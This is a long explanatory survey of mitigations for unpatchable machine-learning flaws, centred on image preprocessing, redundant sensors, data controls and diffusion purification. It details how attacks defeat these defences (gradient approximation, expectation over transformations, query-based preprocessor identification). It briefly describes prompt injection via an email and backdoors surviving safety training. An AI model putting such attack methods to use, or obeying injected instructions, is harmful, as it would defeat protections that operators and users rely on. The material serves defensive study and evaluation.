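# Protecting machine-learning systems that cannot be patched: input preprocessing, redundant sensors and controlled data collection

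## Why flaws in trained models often go unpatched, and what can be done instead

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from data. Engineers choose its general form, collect a large set of examples, and run an optimisation procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit the examples well. These models recognise faces, sort malware from harmless files, help steer cars and answer questions in plain language. They also have security flaws. Someone who controls what a camera films, or who writes some of the documents in a training set, can sometimes make a model give a wrong answer of their choice.

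The usual remedy for a flaw in ordinary software is a patch, a change to the program that removes the flaw. Trained models can seldom be patched both cheaply and completely, so their operators often leave a flaw in place and reduce the risk by other means, called non-patch mitigations. In *Securing AI*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn and Hoffman (2022) named three kinds that they thought researchers were neglecting: preprocessing inputs before the model receives them, using independent or redundant sensors, and collecting inputs or training data in ways that make tampering harder or less effective.

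### What a patch does, and why a model rarely has one

Most vulnerabilities in ordinary software come from programming mistakes. For example, a programmer forgets to check the length of an input before copying it into memory, and an attacker sends an input long enough to overwrite something important. The fix is a few lines of code. The vendor releases a new version, which removes the vulnerability for everyone who installs it, usually with little loss of speed or function.

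Much security practice depends on repairs of this kind. The MITRE Corporation leads the CVE programme (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), which gives catalogued flaws an identifier, and scanning tools match the version numbers of installed software against the catalogue. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a web server, where a scanner that finds Apache version 2.2.31 can look up the flaw CVE-2017-9788 and prompt the owner to upgrade. The paper defines a fix as a step that removes the vulnerable code or retires the system, and a mitigation, such as filtering network traffic, as a step that reduces the impact while leaving the code in place.

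Some flaws in machine-learning systems can be patched like any other software bug. For example, memory errors in TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, get CVE identifiers and patches. Flaws in a trained model are harder to fix because training optimises the parameters together, and there is rarely a single line of code or a single parameter that a programmer could correct.

The best-studied flaw of this sort is the *adversarial example*, an input altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. For example, noise too faint for a person to notice might make an image classifier label a photograph of a cat as a lorry. Researchers who test defences have to state how much alteration they allow, a limit called the *perturbation budget*. With a budget of 8/255 per pixel value, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, an attacker may change a value of 100 to anything from 92 to 108. The budget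 is a convention that makes tests comparable, and a real attacker, such as someone putting a sticker on a road sign, has no reason to stay within it.

### Four reasons for leaving a flaw in place

Lohn and Hoffman call many deployed systems inherently vulnerable, meaning that the vendor knows of a flaw and cannot or does not fix it. They give four reasons. A complete fix may not exist. Retraining may cost too much. A more secure model may perform too badly at its ordinary task. And protecting against one attack may make another easier.

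*Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2018) describes the winning entry in a 2018 competition on attacks and defences for image classifiers. Xie, Wu and colleagues observed that small perturbations of an image produce noise in the features that a network computes from it. They designed networks that remove some of this noise internally, and also used adversarial training, in which engineers generate adversarial examples during training and feed them to the model with the correct labels.

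Lohn and Hoffman report that the defence lowered accuracy from 79% to 62% and required additional training on over a billion images. The accuracy that a defence loses on unattacked inputs is its *clean cost*, here 17 percentage points. Lohn and Hoffman add that the system still failed against the same kind of alteration more than half the time. The share of inputs that a system handles correctly under a stated attack is its *robust accuracy*, which varies widely with the attack and means little unless the attack is named. On the ImageNet photo collection, Xie and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 55.7% against an attack that refined its noise in 10 steps, compared with 27.9% for the best earlier method. It fell to 42.6% when the attack used 2,000 steps, and was 50.6% in the competition, against 48 unknown attackers and a secret set of images. The system therefore failed more than half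 the time only against the 2,000-step attack, and failed 44.3% and 49.4% of the time in the other two tests.

GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI described in 2020, is an example of a model left unfixed because of cost. According to Lohn and Hoffman, OpenAI found a bug but decided that it was not critical enough to justify an estimated $4.6 million for retraining. A filter meant to remove text that also occurred in test questions had failed on long documents such as books, and cost made it infeasible to retrain on a corrected dataset, according to OpenAI's paper on the model, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). The bug threatened the reliability of some test scores but was not a security flaw. The case is therefore good evidence that a developer will live with a known defect when retraining is expensive and the harm is modest, but weak evidence about what the same developer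 would do if the defect let attackers take control of a system.

Defending a model against one kind of attack may make it more vulnerable to another. Lohn and Hoffman give the hypothetical example of a system that looks for tanks in images. A defence against alterations that hide a tank may make it easier to alter images so that tanks appear where there are none. They describe the research behind this as early, but if it holds, an operator could be right not to apply an available patch.

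Computer security has faced similar problems before. Fixes for the Spectre and Meltdown flaws in computer processors came slowly and reduced performance. In 2017 the WannaCry attack hit Britain's National Health Service hard because some of its computers still ran Windows XP, for which no patch was available. Lohn and Hoffman cite both cases as precedents. They argue that such problems, exceptional in ordinary software, will be common in models, so decisions about security will shift from vendors to users.

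They also argue that laboratory attacks on models tend to be brittle. A pattern painted on a mobile missile launcher has to work in every frame and from every angle, and one badly shaded view may reveal the launcher. A mitigation that only makes attacks less reliable is therefore more useful if they are already unreliable. Later evidence only partly supports their argument. Among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 adversarial examples, whose creators had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images without optimising anything. Crude attacks can still be numerous. The face-recognition service ID.me counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks in the second half of 2020, using methods including masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people.

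### The limits of fixes in 2025

Both cases come from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks and mitigations that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2025. The taxonomy shows that the 2022 argument still largely held for image classifiers.

The taxonomy compares machine learning with cryptography, where designers can often prove that an algorithm is secure under stated conditions. No such proofs exist for the machine-learning algorithms in wide use, so engineers mostly adopt a mitigation because it appears to work, and a new attack can undo it. Vassilev and colleagues single out three families of defence against adversarial examples that have held up:

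- adversarial training, which usually lowers accuracy on clean data and makes training expensive;
- randomised smoothing, which classifies an input under random noise and returns the most likely answer, again with some loss of accuracy;
- formal verification, which proves mathematically what a network's output will be, but scales poorly to large networks and covers only some of the operations they use.

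Smoothing and verification can supply a *certified defence*, a proof that no attack within stated limits changes the model's output on a given input. For a photograph, the proof might cover every change below a certain total size. Building a model that resists such attacks and keeps its accuracy remained an open problem. Detecting adversarial examples is in general as hard as classifying them correctly.

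The taxonomy finds the same problem in attacks that the 2022 brief hardly discussed. *Prompt injection* places instructions in content that a language model reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. An email might contain a line telling an assistant program to forward the user's messages to a stranger. Vassilev and colleagues found that no current mitigation gave full protection. They suggested that designers assume such attacks are possible wherever a model processes untrusted material, and limit what the model can then do. They also cite a theoretical result about alignment training, the stage at which developers discourage unwanted behaviour. If the model retains any probability of the behaviour, some prompt exists that will bring it out, so training that only makes the behaviour rarer is a partial fix.

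*Data poisoning* means adding or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. In an early case, researchers wrote spam emails full of words from legitimate mail, and a filter trained on them began to reject legitimate messages. A *backdoor* is behaviour learned from poisoned data that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, a face-recognition system with a backdoor can misidentify anyone who wears a certain pair of sunglasses.

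Backdoors come closest to being patchable, since engineers who detect one can try to remove it by pruning the network, retraining it or fine-tuning it (training it further on selected data). But they have to find it first, and many detection methods assume that the trigger has a fixed pattern. Researchers have also planted backdoors in language models that survived later safety training.

### A vulnerability notice with nobody to notify

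The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University publishes notes about software vulnerabilities, normally in a named product whose vendor can act. On 19 March 2020, it published note VU#425163 about a whole class of models, neural networks trained by gradient descent. This standard training procedure changes a network's parameters in small steps that each reduce the error.

The note states the flaw formally. Write f(θ, x) for a network with parameters θ and input x. Ideal training would find the θ with the smallest expected error. That is usually too hard to compute, so gradient descent delivers a good enough approximation, θ̂. The flaw is that an attacker can take an input x with

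f(θ̂, x) = y

and find a second input x′, differing from x by less than some ε, such that

f(θ̂, x′) = y′

where y′ is a different label, even one of the attacker's own choosing. The quantity ε is the perturbation budget. The definition leaves its size open, and it cannot hold for every ε, because a small enough change to a clearly classified image will not move it across a boundary between labels. In practice the budgets that suffice are often too small for people to notice.

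Because the note described no particular product, CERT/CC notified no vendors. The severity score is 0, and the fields used to calculate it are blank. The note's examples are audio that a speech recogniser transcribes as a sentence the attacker chose, eyeglass frames that make a face recogniser name the wrong person, and stickers on a closed road course that made a Tesla on Autopilot change lanes. CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution. It recommended adversarial training and testing, along with ordinary defence in depth, which means surrounding the model with other protections.

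Spring and colleagues, three of whom co-wrote the note, looked for precedents in cryptography. The DES cipher and the MD5 hash function also had flaws in the algorithm itself, which every product using them inherited. Users could eventually move to stronger algorithms that did the same job, but neural networks have no such replacement.

US rules tell federal agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities. People usually take "known" to mean listed in the National Vulnerability Database, which accepts only flaws with a CVE identifier. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) counted two CVEs that MITRE recognised for machine-learning systems. A flaw that the firm Skylight Cyber found in Cylance's malware detector received a CERT/CC note but no CVE. An agency could therefore comply fully with its patching rules without ever considering a flaw of this kind.

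### What the attacker knows

CERT/CC wrote in VU#425163 that preprocessing the data, which operators might do instead of patching, does not work as a defence when the adversary is aware of it. Two years later, Lohn and Hoffman put preprocessing first on their list of promising mitigations.

The two positions are less far apart than they look, because they can concern different attackers. Suppose a company classifies customers' photographs with a publicly available model and compresses each photograph first. A *grey-box attacker* knows the model but not the defence in front of it, and so prepares noise against the bare model, which the compression may destroy. An *adaptive attacker* knows about the compression too, and searches for noise that survives it. (Vassilev and colleagues use "gray-box" more loosely, for any attacker with partial knowledge, and count adaptive attacks as white-box,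 meaning attacks with full knowledge.)

The likely attacker depends on the system. Somebody who sends the same crude forgery to a hundred companies will not study each one's defences, but somebody with a single valuable target might. Vassilev and colleagues insist on testing defences against strong adaptive attacks, since many published image defences looked good in weak tests and then failed. That seems the right default, because a company can rarely be sure that its preprocessing will stay secret, and a result against a grey-box attacker holds only while it is secret.

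### Where the three measures act

In a camera-based system, a camera records a scene as a file, the file travels over a cable or a network, software decodes and resizes it, the model computes an output, and another program or a person acts on that output. The mitigations act at different points in this process, except for controlled data collection, which takes place before the model is trained.

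A *preprocessor* g sits immediately in front of the model f, so the system computes f(g(x)) instead of f(x). It may transform the input, as compression does, or screen it and reject what looks suspicious. The parameters of f don't change, so this is the easiest measure to add to a model already in service, but g can remove only what it can distinguish from legitimate content.

Redundant sensors give the system more than one source of information. *Sensor fusion* combines their readings into one estimate or decision, either before a model processes them or afterwards by a vote among separate outputs. This can help if an attack on one sensor leaves the others intact. For example, stickers that change how a stop sign looks to a camera do not change its shape for a laser scanner. Redundancy does not protect against a *common-cause failure*, in which one event or attack disables several supposedly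 independent components together, as fog can blind two cameras.

Even without fog, using several kinds of data may not protect a model. Vassilev and colleagues report that a model trained only on clean examples still seems vulnerable when an attacker perturbs just one kind, and that researchers have built attacks on several kinds at once. An operator can add a sensor to a deployed system and compare its reading with the existing model's output, but combining the sensor's data with other inputs inside the model usually requires new training.

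Controlled data collection protects inputs at the sensor and on the link from the sensor to the computer. For example, a camera might attach a cryptographic signature to each image so that the receiving computer can detect any later change. This can also be added to a system already in use, but a signature does not protect against a misleading object in front of the lens.

Controlled collection of training data acts at an earlier stage, by determining what the model is trained on and therefore what its parameters become. In one simple form, the publisher of a dataset releases a cryptographic hash, or short fingerprint, of each file. Anyone who downloads the data can then check the files against the hashes and detect any that someone has replaced since the hashes were made.

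Such controls protect only models trained after the controls are in place. If a deployed model learned a backdoor from poisoned files, deleting those files from the dataset leaves the backdoor in the model's parameters. To remove it, the developer would have to successfully repair the model or retrain it on the cleaned data, and the cost of retraining is one reason vendors leave flaws unfixed.

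## Compressing and randomising images before classification

The simplest preprocessors compress or resize an image. Either step takes a few lines of code, and most image software already does both. In late 2017 two research teams proposed steps of this kind as defences against adversarial examples. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) accepted both papers for its 2018 meeting, but in the same year as the meeting a third team reduced the accuracy of classifiers using either defence to zero.

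### Why compression might remove an attack

The noise in an adversarial example is faint and has a precise structure. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after someone saves it as a JPEG, a format that discards fine detail, so compression might destroy the noise and keep the cat. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, tried five transformations on ImageNet photographs:

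- cropping and rescaling, which cuts 30 random squares of 90 × 90 pixels from a 224 × 224 image, enlarges each one and averages the model's predictions;
- bit-depth reduction, which rounds every pixel value to one of eight levels;
- JPEG compression at quality 75 out of 100;
- total variance minimisation, which drops about half of the pixel values at random and reconstructs the simplest image that fits the rest;
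- image quilting, which replaces each patch of 5 × 5 pixels with a similar patch from a database of a million patches, all cut from clean photographs.

Quilting takes the idea furthest, since the finished image contains only pixels that the attacker never touched.

Guo and colleagues attacked ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with four published methods. The attacks were grey-box, meaning that the attacker did not know about the transformation. Without a defence, they nearly always succeeded. The network classified 40–60% of the altered images correctly with cropping, and 30–40% with total variance minimisation or quilting. No defence could have exceeded 76%, the network's accuracy on clean images.

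Training new networks on transformed images improved the results a great deal. Quilting then withstood 80–90% of attacks prepared against the original network. Accuracy on clean images was between 65% and 70% with cropping, total variance minimisation and quilting, a drop of roughly 6 to 11 percentage points. But the main attraction of a preprocessor is that it doesn't require training a new network. And when attackers prepared their noise against the new networks, still without knowing the transformation, JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction became weak defences. With the other three transformations, the networks classified at most about half of the images correctly.

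*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) used random resizing and padding instead. Each 299 × 299 image was resized to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels, then placed at a random position in a black frame of 331 × 331. An image of r × r pixels fits into the frame in (332 − r)² ways. Summing over r from 299 to 330 gives 12,528 possible patterns, and the attacker cannot know which one the system will draw.

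Randomly resizing and padding images before classification required no retraining. On 5,000 images that every tested network had classified correctly, the defence lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 2.7 percentage points when there was no attack. C&W, a strong attack that refines its noise over many steps, reduced the Inception-v3 network's accuracy to 0%, and the defence restored it to 96.9%. In a 2017 competition, the same defence combined with an adversarially trained network came second among 107 entries.

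Xie and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the randomisation and designed noise to work on 21 chosen patterns at once. The defended Inception-v3 classified 62.9% of images correctly under C&W and 32.8% under a simpler, single-step attack. They did not test an attack on all 12,528 patterns, which they called "computationally impossible".

### How an attacker gets past a rounding step

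Most attacks on image classifiers follow a gradient, which measures how fast the model's error changes as each pixel value increases. The attacker slightly raises the values with a positive gradient, slightly lowers those with a negative one, and then recalculates the gradient. The attacker repeats these steps until the label changes or the perturbation reaches its size limit.

Now suppose that the preprocessor g in a defended system f(g(x)) rounds each pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32, and that one pixel has the value 107. Rounding turns it into 96. It also turns 106 and 108 into 96, so a small change to this pixel has no effect on the output. The graph of g is a staircase, flat everywhere except at the jumps, one of which is at 112. By the chain rule of calculus, the slope for this pixel is

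d/dx f(g(x)) = f′(g(x)) · g′(x) = f′(g(x)) · 0 = 0

The same happens at almost every value of every pixel. An attack that follows the gradient therefore never changes the image, and the defence looks perfect when tested against such an attack.

The model is as easy to fool as before, though. Raising the pixel from 107 to 113 is within a budget of 8/255, and it changes the rounded value from 96 to 128, so the model receives a change over five times larger than the one the attacker made. A little under half of all possible pixel values lie within 8 of a point where the rounded value jumps, and a 224 × 224 colour image contains about 150,000 values. The attacker only lacks a way to find out whether to raise or lower each one.

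Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found one. A useful preprocessor must leave the image almost unchanged, because otherwise the model could not recognise it. So g(x) ≈ x, and the function that returns x itself, called the identity, has a slope of 1. The attacker runs the image forward through the real g and the real f. On the backward pass, when calculating the slopes, the attacker treats g as the identity:

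∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x̂ ≈ ∇ₓ f(x) at x = g(x̂)

In the example, the attacker calculates the slope of the model's error at 96, the rounded value. If the slope is positive, the attacker raises the pixel from 107 to 108, then 109, and so on. The rounded value stays at 96 until the pixel passes 112, then jumps in the direction the attacker wanted. Individual steps are often inexact, but these inaccuracies matter little over many steps. The attacks in the paper ran for between 100 and 10,000 steps.

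Athalye and colleagues named the method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. It needs the real preprocessing function g on the forward pass. When they used an approximation on both passes against some other defences, the attack became many times weaker or failed.

Randomisation calls for a different method, an existing one called Expectation over Transformation. Write t for one random transformation, such as one choice of size and position. The attacker looks for noise that works on average over all the transformations the system might draw. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

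∇ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ f(t(x))]

At each step, the attacker draws a few new transformations at random, calculates the gradient for each, and moves the image in the average direction. A small random sample gives a good enough estimate of the average that the attacker does not have to try all 12,528 patterns. Against another randomised defence, which switched off parts of the network at random, ten draws per step were enough. Xie and colleagues instead used the same 21 patterns at every step, and the resulting noise fitted those patterns too closely to work well on others.

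Quilting and total variance minimisation are both random and hard to differentiate, so Athalye and colleagues combined the two methods against them.

### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues examined nine ICLR 2018 papers that reported, without proof, robustness against attackers with full knowledge of the system. Seven of the defences relied on what the team called "obfuscated gradients", meaning that they deprived the attacker of useful gradients without making the model harder to fool. The team broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

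The table gives the accuracy that remained. Pixel values run from 0 to 1 here, so a budget of 0.031 per value is about 8/255. The two budgets marked RMS (root mean square) limit the typical change across the whole image, so a single pixel may change by more.

| Defence | Images | Budget | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression, quilting and the other transformations of Guo and colleagues | ImageNet | 0.005 RMS | 0% |
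| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0.031 per value | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding (a stepwise code for pixel values) | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 per value | 0% |
| Switching off parts of the network at random | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 per value | 0% |
| Detecting unusual distances between an input and its neighbours | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 per value | 5% |
| PixelDefend (cleaning with a generative model) | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 per value | 9% |
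| Defense-GAN (cleaning with another generative model) | MNIST | 0.005 RMS | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 per value | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 per value | 15% |

For each of 1,000 ImageNet images, the attackers picked a wrong label at random and succeeded in making the system give that label, which is harder than causing just any mistake. For random resizing and padding, they counted an attack as successful only if the system was wrong in all ten runs.

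The budget for the first row is uncertain because the paper's summary gives 0.005, while its text gives a root-mean-square change of 0.05 (0.01 on the scale Guo and colleagues used). The text describes this as the smallest budget they had considered.

Results on one dataset in the table are a poor guide to results on another, because MNIST consists of handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 of tiny pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet of photographs in a thousand classes. Adversarial training and JPEG compression were tested on different datasets, so the 47-point gap between them does not show how much better adversarial training is. The five rows with CIFAR-10 and a budget of 0.031 can be compared. In those rows, adversarial training kept 47% and the other four defences kept between 0% and 9%. Adding PixelDefend to adversarial training gave no further protection, and a network that combined adversarial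 training with thermometer encoding kept only 30%. However, adversarial training changes the model, so it is not an option for an operator who cannot retrain.

The grey-box results of Guo and colleagues held up, and Athalye and colleagues reproduced the accuracy of over 60% that the best transformations had reached against a weak version of the attack. But contrary to the prediction, a random, non-differentiable step did not hold up against an attacker who knew about it. Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that quilting might do better against an attacker who does not know exactly how the system quilts.

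"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" also lists signs that researchers should be suspicious of their own results. One is that a single-step attack does better than a many-step attack, which should be stronger. The results for random resizing and padding fit this pattern, with 32.8% accuracy under the single-step attack and 62.9% under C&W. The comparison is rough, because C&W looks for the smallest change that works, while the single-step attack used a fixed and fairly large one.

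Researchers then started testing their defences more carefully. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that almost no defence papers tried an adaptive attack, one designed for the specific defence, in 2017, while a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. They chose thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and defeated all of them, using simpler attacks than the original researchers had tried. Many of those researchers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues advise attackers to include preprocessing steps in the attack wherever possible, and argue that adaptive attacks cannot be automated because each defence needs its own. They conclude that nobody had yet shown that the thirteen ideas work, but not that the ideas are worthless.

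This gives operators reason to distrust any published accuracy figure for a preprocessor, even one backed by an adaptive test. It also supports CERT/CC's warning that preprocessing does not work against an adversary who knows about it.

### When the attacker does not know the preprocessor

All these attackers had the model's parameters, but someone attacking an online service often has only the label it returns. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced a method for this situation. The attacker starts with an image so heavily altered that the label is already wrong, then gradually reduces the alteration, sending each version to the service and keeping the changes that leave the label wrong.

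Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, tested decision-based attacks on a ResNet-18 classifier. They measured the size of the final alteration to an image as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With a standard attack, the alteration averaged 3.7 on the bare classifier and 28.5 when the system first resized or compressed images without the attacker's knowledge.

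The simplest way to resize an image from 1024 × 1024 to 224 × 224 pixels keeps about one pixel in 21 and discards the rest. An attacker who does not know which pixels are kept spreads noise over the whole image and wastes queries on changes that never reach the model.

These figures measure how large the alteration still is after a given number of queries, not how many queries an attacker needs. In the tests that varied the number of queries, alterations stopped shrinking after about 10,000 queries, and the uninformed attacker's stayed larger than the informed attacker's. An unknown preprocessor therefore protects a service where an attack has to escape human notice.

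The protection lasts until the attacker identifies the preprocessor, which takes surprisingly little effort. Sitawarin and colleagues did it by guessing and checking:

1. They searched for two nearly identical images, differing by one step (1/255) in a single pixel, that the system labelled differently. This took about 40 queries. Such a pair is unstable, so almost any further change that reaches the model is likely to alter one of the two labels.
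2. They guessed a preprocessor, for example resizing to 224 pixels by a particular formula.
3. They changed both images in ways that this preprocessor would erase, and sent them to the system. If the labels stayed the same in repeated trials, they accepted the guess. If a label changed, they tried another.

The procedure needed an average of 49 queries to identify a commonly used resizing step on public models hosted by Hugging Face, 52 for a crop and 70 for a JPEG setting. It needed 632 if the attacker had to consider every image size from 200 to 800 pixels. An attacker has to make these queries only once and can then attack any number of images.

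Attackers who knew which preprocessor was in use avoided most of the difficulty it added. For one attack, the size of the alteration needed to fool the system fell from 16.5 to 3.7 with the simplest form of resizing, compared with 3.6 when there was no preprocessor. With JPEG compression at quality 60, it fell from 9.2 to 1.5, which made the system easier to fool than the model without a preprocessor, although this was not true for every attack tested.

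Sitawarin and colleagues' informed attack still needed alterations of between 6.6 and 15.8 against compression programs that are themselves neural networks. Their claim that informed attacks work as well as attacks on the model alone is therefore too strong for this group of preprocessors. They cite other researchers who found that adding a little random noise to each input hindered all decision-based attacks known at the time. Random noise would presumably interfere with the guessing procedure too, since the unstable pair would no longer get consistent labels.

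More recent evidence suggests that attacks on real services are harder than attacks in the laboratory. Earlier studies reported attack success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but Wu, Rowlands and Wahlstrom (2025), in *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, found attacks less effective when they ran them directly on commercial cloud services. They attribute the difference to common mistakes in earlier evaluations. This is a workshop paper and does not isolate the effect of preprocessing, so it is better evidence that these attacks are difficult than that any particular defence works.

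### What attackers do in practice

Perhaps few attackers would go to this trouble. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that attackers mostly use simple tactics, and that security staff have therefore given defences against adversarial examples a low priority. Their case studies include the 100 crudely altered phishing pages that the NIST taxonomy also cites and, according to the paper's website, a 2021 anti-phishing competition.

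Phishing is a good place to look for such evidence because companies already use image models there. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) explains that some detectors check whether a web page looks like a well-known brand's page. In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied messages that had passed every automated filter before recipients at five companies reported them over ten months. To examine these messages, they had to build software that could get around cloaking, which shows a harmless page to automated scanners and the real one to the victim. An attacker who uses cloaking doesn't need to alter pixels, because the detector never receives the fraudulent page.

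Compression and random resizing are weak defences, and I think they mostly fail even against weak attackers. They remove faint noise, which the attackers in these studies rarely used. For example, a grey bar across a logo is still there after JPEG compression.

These preprocessors would stop only attackers who run published attack software on a public copy of the model and never check the result against the real system. There is little evidence about how common such attackers are, and some published attacks would work despite the preprocessor. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) describes an attack that randomly resizes and pads the image at every step, so that the noise also works on models the attacker has never had access to. This noise is more likely to survive a random resizing step that the attacker doesn't know about.

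The evidence for simple tactics is also incomplete, because researchers can only study attacks that somebody noticed. The five-company study collected only messages that a recipient had recognised as attacks. Such a collection would not include an optimised image that fooled both the model and the people looking at it.

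## Cleaning images with diffusion models before an AI agent reads them

A purifier redraws each image with a generative model, a network that has learned from many examples what photographs look like, and passes the new version to the classifier. JPEG compression, by contrast, applies the same fixed rules to every image. PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, two of the defences that Athalye and colleagues attacked in 2018, were purifiers. Since 2022 most purifiers have used diffusion models, the kind of network behind many image generators. Early tests suggested that these purifiers protected classifiers better than adversarial training did. Most of that protection disappeared in later, stricter tests, but diffusion purifiers still did far better than JPEG compression in a 2026 test on an AI shopping agent.

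### Adding noise in order to remove it

Engineers train a diffusion model by adding random noise to photographs and teaching a network to estimate what they added. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time until an image appears. A purifier starts it from a noisy copy of the real input instead, so the finished image resembles that input. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced a purifier called DiffPure, which works as follows:

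1. Add random noise to the input, up to a chosen level.
2. Remove the noise with a pretrained diffusion model, in many small steps.
3. Pass the result to the classifier, whose parameters stay the same.

The noise level t runs from 0 (no noise) to 1 (nothing but noise). The noisy image is

x(t) = √α · xₐ + √(1 − α) · ε

where xₐ is the attacked image, ε is random noise drawn separately for every pixel value, and α falls from 1 to nearly 0 as t rises. At t = 0.1, the level that Nie and colleagues used for the tiny CIFAR-10 pictures, α is about 0.9 under a common noise schedule. The picture then keeps about 95% of its contrast, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 41 on the scale from 0 to 255. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 has moved each value by at most 8, so the noise drowns most of the attack. A cat survives because it covers many pixels, and noise that differs from pixel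 to pixel largely averages out over an area.

More noise drowns more of the attack, but it also drowns small details, which the diffusion model then replaces with plausible guesses. Nie and colleagues proved a result about each effect. As t rises, the distributions of clean and attacked images move closer together, until almost nothing distinguishes them. But the purified image x̂ may also move further from the clean original x. With high probability,

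‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖εₐ‖ + √(e^(2γ) − 1) · C₁ + γ · C₂

where ‖εₐ‖ is the size of the attacker's alteration, C₁ and C₂ are constants, and γ grows with t from a starting value of 0. The last two terms are the allowance for lost detail. Even at its smallest, the bound equals the size of the alteration, so it does not prove that purification removes an attack. The case for the method rests on tests.

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, measured how the purifier's noise level affects accuracy on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on clean images fell steadily as they raised the noise level from 0.03 to 0.3. Accuracy under attack rose until the level reached 0.2 and then fell, because the purifier was removing more of the image detail the classifier needed than of the attack.

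### Attacks with the wrong gradients

Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure achieved 89.02% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 70.64% robust accuracy against attacks with a budget of 8/255. The best adversarially trained network of the same design, without extra training data, reached 65.24% robust accuracy. DiffPure also did well against alterations that adversarial training had not covered, such as slight geometric distortions. Nie and colleagues acknowledged that it was too slow for real-time tasks and could not handle colour changes.

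Nie and colleagues had tested an adaptive attacker. Computing the gradient is harder here than for compression, because the purifier runs a large network many times in succession, and storing every intermediate result takes too much memory. They used the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving a second equation to obtain the gradient. The method is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on how well a numerical solver handles the equations.

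Lee and Kim avoided the solver by building a substitute purifier that removed the same amount of noise in fewer steps. They calculated the gradient directly through the substitute and tested the resulting images on the real purifier. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 74.38% with the adjoint method and 46.84% with the substitute. GDMP, a purifier from *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification* (2022), steers the denoising towards the original input. Its robust accuracy fell from 75.59% with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, the shortcut that had defeated compression, to 24.06% with a substitute. *ADBM* (2024), which mainly proposes a new purifier, independently reported a robust accuracy of 45.83% for DiffPure.

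These results reversed the comparison with adversarial training on CIFAR-10, where Lee and Kim measured about 66% for the best adversarially trained network of the same size. On the larger ImageNet photographs, with a budget of 4/255, adversarial training (39.11%) and DiffPure (38.71%) were about equal. Adding a purifier to one adversarially trained network lowered its robust accuracy from 69.03% to 58.24%. An operator who already has a robust classifier could therefore weaken it by adding a purifier.

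*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024; published at NeurIPS 2025) reports more mistakes in the code that researchers had used for these attacks. Some implementations rounded the noise levels differently on the forward and backward passes, so they computed the gradient of a slightly different calculation from the one under attack. Others averaged over too few random draws to get a reliable direction.

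The diffusion model used for purification is itself a neural network, so an attacker with accurate gradients can choose an input that makes it draw features of the wrong class. The classifier then correctly classifies the altered image it receives. Kassis and colleagues also argue, for this reason, that the usual explanation of why purification works is mistaken. Its supporters expected the diffusion model to turn any input back into a natural image, leaving the attacker only the classifier to fool.

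### Submitting the same image ten times

The noise is random, so purifying the same image twice gives two slightly different results. Most early tests purified each adversarial image once and checked whether the label was correct. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) objected in *DiffHammer* that many attackers can try again and need only one success, as when somebody tries to log in with a forged photograph.

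Suppose an adversarial image fools the system on a fraction p of draws. If the draws are independent, the defence withstands M submissions of that image with probability (1 − p)^M. For p = 0.1 and ten submissions, this is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so the attacker has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. In a test with a single draw, the defence would appear to work against this image nine times out of ten.

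The formula applies to one image at a time, so using a dataset's average error in it gives the wrong answer. On clean CIFAR-10 images, Wang and colleagues found that DiffPure and its classifier were right on 90.98% of single draws and got all ten draws right for 76.56% of images. If every image had the same 9% chance of error, only 39% would have been classified correctly on all ten draws, so the errors are concentrated in a minority of difficult images. Under attack, the purifiers that Wang and colleagues tested kept less than 30% of images safe over ten draws.

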